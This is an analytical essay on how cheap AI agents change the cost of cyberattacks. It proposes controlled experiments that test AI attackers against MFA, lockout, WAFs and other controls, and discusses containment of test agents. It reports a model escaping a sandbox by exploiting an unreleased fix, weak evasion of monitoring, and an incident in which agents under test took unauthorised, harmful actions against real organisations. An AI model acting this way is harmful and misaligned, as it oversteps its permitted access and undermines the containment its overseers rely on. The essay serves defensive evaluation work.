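The Linux results give the distinction some support. Mythos Preview found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences kept it from turning any of them into a working exploit, even after several thousand scans. When it started as an ordinary user on the machine, it produced nearly a dozen working exploits, each combining two to four flaws.

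Controls that add work deter attackers by making an attack cost more than it is worth. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, cites an intrusion in which an attacker using AI did an estimated two weeks of human work in less than ten hours. Suppose those two weeks are 80 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour, or $8,000, and the break-in is worth $20,000 to a criminal. A control that quadruples the work raises the cost to $32,000, which is more than the break-in is worth. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and quadrupling that to $672 would deter hardly any attackers.

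### Replies from researchers and agencies

Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech and stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that security vendors exaggerate how much AI changes attacks. Criminals have automated their attacks for decades. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one within ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison, and most criminals would rather buy a ready-made service than build something with AI. Hutchins says that old defences, which don't require AI, stop even the fastest attacks.

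This argument is right about repetitive work. A simple script could already spray passwords or scan for open services at almost no cost, so a limit that can't withstand many automated attempts was weak before language models existed. But Slammer repeated one method and couldn't read an error message, work out why a request had failed and write a different request. That used to take a skilled person, and models have made it much cheaper. Hutchins also published the article at the start of September, before most of the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November.

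To check Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's abilities, the research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in developing exploits. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. If so, keeping the strongest models private would do little to keep attacks expensive.

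Public agencies accept that AI makes attacks cheaper, but they mostly recommend familiar defences. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury jointly said that current models exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and do so faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) also warns of faster exploitation on a larger scale. Yet the British government told businesses to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, according to the trade association techUK. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI recommended security updates, access controls, careful configuration and logging.

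This is good advice for companies that haven't done the basics, but it doesn't show the others which of their existing limits depend on an attacker losing patience. Lorica suggests that companies look for those limits.

### What each control costs the attacker

Controls make attackers spend different things. Cheap agents reduce some of these costs a lot and others not at all.

| What the attacker spends | Controls | What changes with many cheap agents |
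|---|---|---|
| A guess on an account | Account lockout | No extra guesses, but better ones |
| An internet address | IP reputation, limits per address | The price of an address stays the same, and more agents may need more addresses |
| Waiting time | Limits per account or key | The wait is as long, but costs almost nothing |
| Skilled work | WAFs, CAPTCHAs, bot detection | The cost falls sharply |
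| A person's approval | Push prompts, texted codes, help-desk checks | Asking becomes cheaper, but people can still refuse or report it |
| A key on a device | Passkeys, token binding | Nothing, unless the agents find a way around the key |

The number of accounts and the lockout settings determine how many guesses an attacker can make, but a model can sometimes find information that makes most guessing unnecessary. Mythos Preview did this while attacking a file server that ran the FreeBSD operating system. One step required a value with more than four billion possibilities. The model found that the server's reply to an ordinary request would contain most of the information it needed, which left only a few guesses.

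An attacker pays very little while an agent waits, because an idle model uses no tokens. A human attacker can also leave a script running overnight, but someone has to come back, read the results and decide what to do next. An agent can read the results and choose the next step overnight, for 100 companies.

Limits that never reset, such as WhatsApp's lifetime cap, are closer to hard barriers than limits that renew, and could be used more often where ordinary users would rarely reach them.

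Human approval is harder to classify. Suppose, using invented rates, that each phishing message has a 2% chance of getting an employee to approve a login and a 1% chance of being reported.

| Messages sent | Chance of at least one approval | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 18% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% |

An attacker who has an agent write 200 phishing messages will almost certainly get in, but someone at the company will probably report one. The result then depends on how quickly the security team reads the report and ends the stolen session. Sending more messages helps the attacker much less if the company uses passkeys.

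### An estimate for MFA and a WAF

A rough formula combines a control's block rate with the other things that determine its effect:

Share of successful attacks removed = route share × coverage × block rate × (1 − substitution)

Route share is the fraction of successful attacks that would use the route the control protects. Coverage is the fraction of those attacks that meet the control. The block rate is the fraction of them that the control stops. Substitution is the fraction of blocked attackers who then succeed another way.

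The table illustrates the formula with pessimistic and optimistic assumptions, because no study has measured all four inputs for the same group of companies.

| | MFA, low | MFA, high | WAF, low | WAF, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route share | 40% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Coverage | 60% | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| Block rate | 76% | 99% | 39% | 94% |
| Substitution | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Successful attacks removed | 9% | 68% | 0.5% | 11% |

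For MFA, the high estimate of the route share is 80%, the share of access brokers' break-ins that used credentials. The low estimate is half that, 40%, because some of those credentials probably belonged to software or to accounts that already had MFA. One block rate is Google's figure for text codes against targeted attackers, and the other is Microsoft's figure for leaked passwords, rounded up.

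The WAF's route shares start from the 17% of the brokers' break-ins that used software flaws, only some of which would have been in websites. The low block rate comes from the VAmPI test, in which the attacks' success rate fell from 98% to 60%, a relative drop of 39%. The high block rate is based on how rarely SQL injection attacks written by language models got past ModSecurity and Coraza. The WAF coverage figures and all the substitution figures are guesses.

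The range for MFA is wide, and the block rate, which is the best-measured input, contributes least to it. Starting from the optimistic case, lowering only the block rate from 99% to 76% reduces the result from 68% to 52%. Lowering only the coverage reduces the result to 43%, lowering only the substitution assumption reduces it to 38%, and lowering only the route share reduces it to 34%. A security team that wants to know how much MFA protects the company would probably learn more by looking for login pages without it than by reading another study of block rates.

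The WAF's effect looks small mainly because few of the brokers' break-ins used the route it protects. If agents that hunt for flaws in websites accounted for most break-ins, raising that route's share to 70%, the optimistic estimate of the WAF's effect would rise from 11% to 53%. But such agents would also be better at getting past the WAF. With the lower block rate of 39%, the estimate would be 22%.

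Many cheap agents can also attack the same company repeatedly, so a control that blocks nearly every attempt can still let an attacker in. If MFA blocks 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts on one company, the chance that MFA blocks them all is only 37%, and the optimistic result falls from 68% to 25%. The attacker would need many valid passwords, or employees who keep receiving prompts without reporting them. This calculation applies to codes and push prompts, where success depends partly on catching someone at a bad moment, but not to passkeys.

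### Switching from the login to a software flaw

Substitution, where an attacker switches to another route after one is blocked, is the hardest input to estimate and may be changing the fastest. An unskilled attacker with a stolen password has few options after MFA blocks the login, but a capable model can look for a flaw in the login page, the VPN device or any other system that answers requests from the internet.

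Some of these flaws bypass the login itself. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found web applications that let a stranger log in without the password or two-factor code, and others that let a stranger become an administrator. Correct MFA settings may make no difference against such flaws. The model also found a flaw in a widely used cryptography library that bypassed certificate checks.

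Keeping software up to date helps, but it doesn't fully close this route. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in the latest version of a widely used database system. An attacker who could reach the server over the network could use the flaw to run commands there. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a model exploiting a flaw before the corrected version was released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to escape from a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code), found that the sandbox's developers had added a likely security fix to their public code 55 minutes before the test began. The model identified the flaw and had a working exploit within five hours of the fix, but the developers didn't release the corrected version for another four days. A company that installed every release on the day it came out would have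 been exposed for nearly all of that time.

Searching for a flaw costs money and can fail. Carlini and colleagues ran their system about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for just under $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, but the most serious one only let an attacker crash machines. They note that the run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

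An attacker with a working exploit can use it against every company that runs the same software until the developer fixes the flaw and customers install the fix. An exploit that cost $20,000 to develop and worked on 1,000 companies would cost $20 per company. A stolen password usually opens an account at only one company. Using an exploit instead of a stolen password is therefore cheapest per company for an attacker with many possible victims, although that attacker also has the least need to break into any particular one.

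How well these limits protect a company also depends on how many products it exposes to the internet. Suppose an agent that fails at the login has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each exposed product, independently of the others. The agent then has a 27% chance of getting in if the company exposes three products, and a 65% chance if it exposes ten.

An agent also has to find the weak product among the others. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* found that models did significantly worse when harmless machines surrounded the vulnerable ones. But the models it tested were older and much weaker than the Astra models, so harmless machines may not slow current agents much.

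### What Irregular's results say about hardened targets

The tests in Irregular's *FrontierCyber* come closer to this question than most. The models attack real phones, databases and other products, which keep their authentication and usual production defences where the test setup allows. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the models where to look. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do that has a fair chance of finding another way in at many companies.

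But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed were not enough for successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the results from Zero Energy, a hardened network that the same model beat in every completed run. The two results are compatible if "hardened" means something different in each case. Zero Energy had strong internal defences, but also gaps such as the router error. Irregular doesn't say what a fully hardened target includes.

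The word "hardened" also matters for OpenAI's Critical rating. According to OpenAI, a model qualifies if it can carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, or if it can develop exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model could meet the first condition and still fail against the best-protected products.

This suggests using a low substitution figure in the estimate for a company that exposes few systems and maintains them very well, and a high one for a company with a dozen ageing portals. The 10% and 50% in the table are reasonable guesses at these figures, but no test has measured how often a model blocked by MFA finds another way in.

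### Whether noisy agents trip the limits

Agents' persistence can also work against them. An agent that tries ten variations of a probable password in a minute may lock the account and leave a record of the lockout, whereas a careful human intruder tries the password once and then stops to think.

Large groups of agents can lock accounts by accident. Suppose 100 agents each choose 20 of the engineering firm's 2,000 accounts at random and guess one password for each, all within 15 minutes. That averages one guess per account, but by chance about 160 accounts would receive three or more. At a threshold of three, all of those accounts would lock, and the help desk would certainly notice. A single program working through the list in order could make 2,000 guesses without locking anyone out.

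Irregular's shorter tests suggest that AI attackers are still weak at staying unnoticed. The tests cover attacking a simulated network, finding and exploiting flaws, and evasion. The table gives the average success rates from two of Irregular's 2026 reports.

| Model | Network attack | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in its own report | 98% | 91% | 56% |
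| GPT-5.6 Sol, in the Astra report | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

Evasion scores hardly changed, while scores in the other two categories reached 100%. The two sets of figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by up to six points, so small gaps between models mean little. GPT-6 Astra never solved two of the 22 challenges, and both must have been evasion challenges because it succeeded every time in the other categories. Irregular had earlier reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each solved all 22 at least once, so if the set was the same, GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse on the hardest evasion tasks.

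Irregular's comments on older models fit this pattern. Its *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says the model's skills transfer less well to real operations where avoiding detection is critical, partly because the model did worse when it had to decide quickly. Its *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* lists operational security, which includes staying hidden, as a remaining limitation.

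These scores are only indirect evidence about login limits. In Irregular's evasion challenges, a model must complete a task without being detected by monitoring systems, such as software that watches for malicious behaviour on a computer. A model that is poor at hiding from that software could still keep its guesses below a lockout threshold, which only requires counting. Irregular says future FrontierCyber challenges could include rate limits and alerts. Its reports give no human scores, so they don't show that a person would have been better at avoiding detection.

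An attacker could fairly easily reduce some of this noise. A shared counter would stop 100 agents from guessing on the same account, and the agents at Hugging Face shared discoveries without being designed to. Noise that comes from poor judgement, such as opening a decoy file or scanning a whole network to find one server, is harder to fix. Nothing in the evasion scores suggests that the agents' judgement is improving quickly.

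How much the noise helps a company depends on what happens after an agent trips a limit. The agent can wait out a ten-minute delay, but if the limit suspends the credential until an employee renews it, the agent loses that route even if no one is watching. When an alert needs a person to respond, that person has less time than many teams plan for. Lorica cites a case in which Google saw an attacker go from one compromised cloud resource to a running campaign of credential theft in under six hours. Lorica therefore advises companies to measure the time from detection to containment and to decide beforehand which accounts the security team can cut off without approval.

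## Building these controls into tests of AI attackers

The substitution figures in the estimate for MFA and WAFs are guesses, because nobody has reported using the same model to attack the same network with and without MFA. Testers could run that experiment today, but they would need a network whose controls they can switch on and off, and many more runs than most evaluations have had.

### A range with the controls in it

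Testers can model their network on the engineering firm. Its directory should hold all 2,000 accounts, because lockout looks much stronger on a network with only 20 accounts. Most of the accounts don't need a computer of their own, so a few dozen virtual machines would be enough for the servers and the most active staff. Outside the firm's network, a small simulated internet would contain the attacker's machine and a few thousand addresses. A login service that runs locally, such as the free program Keycloak, could stand in for Entra ID or Okta.

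| Part of the range | What builders can reproduce | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Single sign-on, app codes, passkeys and session tokens | Flaws and defaults specific to Entra ID or Okta; risk scores based on other customers' logins |
| Enrolled devices | Virtual machines with device certificates and emulated security chips | The protection of a physical chip |
| Simulated users | Daily logins, typing mistakes, set responses to prompts | How often real employees would give in |
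| Account lockout | Active Directory's own lockout, in full | The undisclosed parts of Entra ID's smart lockout |
| Rate limits | Nearly everything, given some background traffic | The traffic peaks of a real business |
| WAF | ModSecurity with the Core Rule Set | Commercial rules, and staff who rewrite them during an attack |
| IP reputation | Labelled addresses and a blocklist that lags behind | Real scores |

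Builders would have to invent the most when simulating IP reputation. They could label each simulated address as belonging to a data centre, an office or a home, and let the agent rent addresses from a fictional proxy seller at realistic prices. The firm's website would challenge visitors from data-centre addresses and block any address some time after its first attack. This can show whether an agent works out that its address is why it is being challenged or blocked, and how much it spends on new ones, but not how accurate a real scoring service is.

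Simulated staff can also reveal a control that is too strict, like the WAF in the VAmPI test. Before any attack begins, the builders should have the staff work through a normal day and loosen any control that repeatedly blocks them.

### Simulated users

On a test network without users, no one can approve an MFA prompt, so it simply blocks the login. At a real company, an employee might approve the prompt, ignore it or report it. A short program can simulate a user by logging in each morning, sometimes mistyping a password, and approving prompts for logins it started itself. When someone else starts the login, the program approves the prompt with one set probability and reports it with another.

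The result depends largely on those probabilities. In Google's study, attackers got past about 1% of push prompts in bulk phishing and 10% in targeted attacks. If an agent has 20 valid passwords and triggers one prompt for each, its chance of getting at least one approval is 18% at the lower rate and 88% at the higher one. Testers should therefore run the test at both rates and report both results.

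Language models could play the employees instead. An agent that wrote a convincing note from technical support could then do better than one that wrote a clumsy note, which a fixed probability doesn't allow. But a model may fall for tricks that no person would, such as hidden instructions in an email, or it may be more suspicious than a tired employee. Testers would have to check the simulated employees against experiments on people. Ghanem said that AISI's cyber team had cut back on human studies of phishing because the risk was already well evidenced, so some of the data for this check should exist.

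### One control at a time, then all of them

The experiment would use one model, one network and eight configurations. One configuration has all the controls off, six have a single control on (MFA, conditional access, lockout, rate limits, the WAF or IP reputation), and one has them all on. Everything else stays the same. Testers should mix the configurations in random order, in case the model's developer changes something halfway through.

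Testers need the last configuration because controls can hide one another's effects. In the earlier example of an agent with two ways in, MFA alone took 28 points off a success rate of 88%. A WAF that fully blocked the website flaw would take off 18, and the two together would take off all 88. A tester who added up the separate effects would expect a drop of only 46 points.

Each configuration would run from two starting points. One starts the agent outside the network with an address on the simulated internet, a list of staff names and a few leaked passwords, some of which still work. The agent needs the passwords because if it never finds one, it never reaches an MFA prompt and MFA appears useless, as it would have on the Fudan team's wiki network. The other starts the agent from a foothold, with control of one employee's laptop while the employee is logged in. Thesis9 reports that AISI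 plans a similar split for the next version of Zero Energy.

The network should be one where the model usually succeeds with the controls off. If it succeeds in only 10% of those runs, a control can lower its success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

### How many runs, and at what price

Suppose the agent's true success rate is 90% without a control and 60% with it. Researchers usually ask for enough runs to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The standard formula for the number of runs in each configuration is:

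n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. With rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the numerator is about 2.83 and the denominator is 0.09. The result is 31.5, which rounds up to 32 runs each. A stricter test designed for small samples would need about 38 runs each.

Published evaluations use far fewer runs than this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses data from The Last Ones, with five runs per model. Comparing five runs with the control to five without would detect a fall from 90% to 60% only about 5% of the time. With ten of each, the comparison would detect it about 15% of the time.

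According to Zorz, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that price, the cost of comparing two configurations depends heavily on how small a difference the testers want to detect.

| Success without and with the control | Runs in each configuration | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 10 | $3,400 |
| 90% and 60% | 32 | $10,800 |
| 90% and 75% | 100 | $33,600 |
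| 90% and 80% | 199 | $66,900 |

The full experiment has eight configurations and two starting points. Running each combination 32 times makes 512 runs, which would cost about $86,000. They would take 7,900 hours one after another, or 16 days on 20 copies of the network. With GPT-6 Astra, they would cost about $220,000 and take about 45 days.

These are probably underestimates. The $168 is a median from runs that all succeeded, but an agent stopped by a control may keep trying until its budget runs out. If the testers capped each run at 200 million tokens, a run would cost at most about $460 at the same price per token, and the whole experiment at most $235,000. Making seven comparisons against the same baseline also increases the risk of a false result. Correcting for that raises the 32 runs to 51, and the total cost at the median price per run to $137,000.

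This is still small compared with the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy. Testers could save a little by leaving the WAF and IP reputation out of the foothold runs, since both protect the perimeter. They could also learn more from each run by scoring the last milestone the agent reached. The Last Ones groups its 32 steps into nine milestones, so this score would show where a control stopped the agent as well as how often.

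Time may be the tighter limit, because evaluators often get a model only shortly before its release. It would make sense to run the full experiment on an already public model and repeat only the most informative configurations on new ones.

### Tests that come close

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* shows that the basic comparison works. With AI defenders present, the attacking agent went from capturing every flag to capturing none on practice networks of 6 and 30 machines, and from compromising all 16 machines to none in a military scenario. In an enterprise scenario, it compromised 45% fewer machines and progressed about a third as fast. But a defender agent changes passwords, closes ports and blocks addresses together, so the results can't be attributed to any one of these changes. The runs on the practice networks also lasted only an hour, and some of the blocked attacks might have succeeded with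 more time.

In *Synthetic APTs*, much the same team (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) then ran 20 attacks on two defended ranges. They used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker and instructed it to imitate five known hacking groups. An AI defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before each attack, and during the attack it could block addresses, lock accounts and isolate services. The attacker had about five and a half hours.

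| | Enterprise range | Military range |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | About 20 machines, with easy movement between them | About 15 machines, in two organisations behind separate firewalls |
| Runs that the attacker won | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Machines taken over in each run | 2 to 12 | None in nine runs, two in the other |

In the one exception, the attacker took the two machines after the defender's session had ended.

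On the military range, one attacker made more than 50,000 password guesses without finding a valid login. Another made more than 80,000, about four a second, and the defender never detected it. Balassone and colleagues credit the separation between parts of the network and don't report whether any account locked. An ordinary lockout rule would have acted on those guesses whether or not the defender noticed them.

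The security tools in the enterprise range came with preset passwords, and in eight of the ten runs the attacker used them to take over Velociraptor, a program for managing the firm's computers remotely. Balassone and colleagues judge that changing such passwords was the most useful thing any defender did. MFA on Velociraptor might have had the same effect, though nobody tried it. In one run, the only machine that survived was a monitoring server with software that blocks an address after repeated failed logins. The defenders also made mistakes familiar to administrators. Some locked themselves out with their own security settings, and one left a readable password on a workstation.

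Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network decides the outcome. The results split ten to nil between the two ranges, but the ranges also differ in their preset passwords and software. The ten runs on each range are strong evidence about that range, but much weaker evidence about which of its features mattered. Moving the preset passwords to the military range, or removing them from the enterprise one, would have separated the effect of the passwords from that of the layout. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes one of the defending models, and one works for the company that supplied the ranges.

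Builders can start from SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, which offers dozens of ready-made scenarios, can run several copies at once and makes custom networks to order. AISI credits SpecterOps with designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks. The catalogue focuses on scale and tested attack routes. It lists no MFA, lockout, rate limits or WAF, but a customer could ask for them.

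Other evaluations include individual controls. Liu and colleagues put free WAFs in front of three PACEbench tasks, the simulated defenders in AgentCyberRange react to failed logins, and Irregular's FrontierCyber keeps a product's own authentication where possible. None of them reports a model's success both with and without MFA or lockout.

### Realism against containment

Commercial CAPTCHAs, real IP reputation and cloud identity providers all operate over the internet, and a capable attacking agent with internet access is dangerous. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing with open internet access took unauthorised, harmful actions against real people and organisations.

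AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff must now justify it for each evaluation. AISI is also adding finer network controls to its ranges, and live monitoring that can block an agent's actions. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes voluntary guidance from US agencies in October that calls for technical limits on test environments, outside monitoring and independent auditors. The guidance also warns developers not to rely only on other AI systems to restrain the model under test.

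Adding controls to a range may make containment harder. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, and a network with every control switched on could be nearly impossible to breach. Runs on such a network therefore need the tightest containment, although they would also gain the most from real cloud services.

One compromise is to give agents partial access to the outside. The review *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents could reach the outside only through an internal proxy and cache for software packages. This setup lets agents download tools but not log in to outside services. Microsoft's cloud customers share the same login address, so a rule that let an agent reach it would also let the agent try passwords on real companies. The testers would need a filter that read every request and allowed only those for their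 own test tenant, and a model that can break into Zero Energy might find a way around it.

It would be safer for a vendor to install a sealed copy of its risk-scoring software on the range, or to score a large set of sample logins in advance so that the testers can replay the scores. Both options depend on the vendor's cooperation, and the replayed scores wouldn't cover a login that nobody anticipated.

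Testers could also attack a real organisation with its consent. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) argues that existing benchmarks ignore important complexities of production systems. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* cites ARTEMIS, a team of AI agents that outperformed nine of ten human testers on a university network of 8,000 machines. Such a test includes real logins, users and clutter. But no university would switch off MFA 32 times to compare results, so this approach is better suited to checking a range's realism than to measuring a control's effect.

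### Whether an easy range is the right test

Some evaluators would object that the controls interfere with the measurement. A safety institute wants to know the most a model can do, and any obstacle could hide an ability that a more patient attacker could draw out. AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and notes that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them. There is also little reason to pay for 512 runs on a defended network if a model can't take over an undefended one.

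That is a good reason to start with an easy range, but once a model wins every run, the score no longer shows its upper limit and testers need a harder range. Stormbreaker, the US Department of Energy's system for testing AI on security tasks, has one mode that makes a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. Another mode systematically changes one or more components, such as the prompts or the environment, and measures the effect. Adding login controls to a range would make it harder and let testers measure how the controls affect the model's performance.

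Leaving the cloud login and the users out of a range also removes ways to break in, so a range without controls isn't always easier to attack. A low score on such a range could therefore understate what a model would achieve against a real company.

The right test also depends on who will use the result. A government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release mostly needs to know the upper limit of the model's abilities, while a hospital deciding what to install next needs to know which control would have stopped the model. Ghanem hoped that AISI's ranges would both inform regulation and produce specific advice for defenders.

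### What a report should disclose

A report should state whether each control was on, switched off, absent or one the agent had already got past at the start. "MFA enabled" is too vague, since it could mean passkeys for everyone or text codes for administrators. The report should give the type, the settings and any exempt accounts. It should also give the agent's starting access, the date of the last software updates, the number of runs, the budget, the internet access and the rates at which simulated users gave in. AISI reported much of this for Zero Energy, including the router error, but left the login controls unclear.

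The most useful addition would be a count of what happened when the agent met each control. An invented entry might read: "App codes covered 1,940 of 2,000 accounts. The agent met a prompt in 21 of 32 runs. It got past the prompt in 3, was stopped there but succeeded by another route in 9, and failed in 9." In this example, MFA blocked the agent in 18 of the 21 runs, or 86%, and half of the blocked runs succeeded by another route. The earlier estimate had to guess that second figure, the substitution rate.

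Testers have a good reason to withhold some details, because, as Ghanem pointed out, solutions to public hacking challenges end up online, where later models can learn from them. Testers can still publish the lockout threshold without revealing the network map or the successful route.
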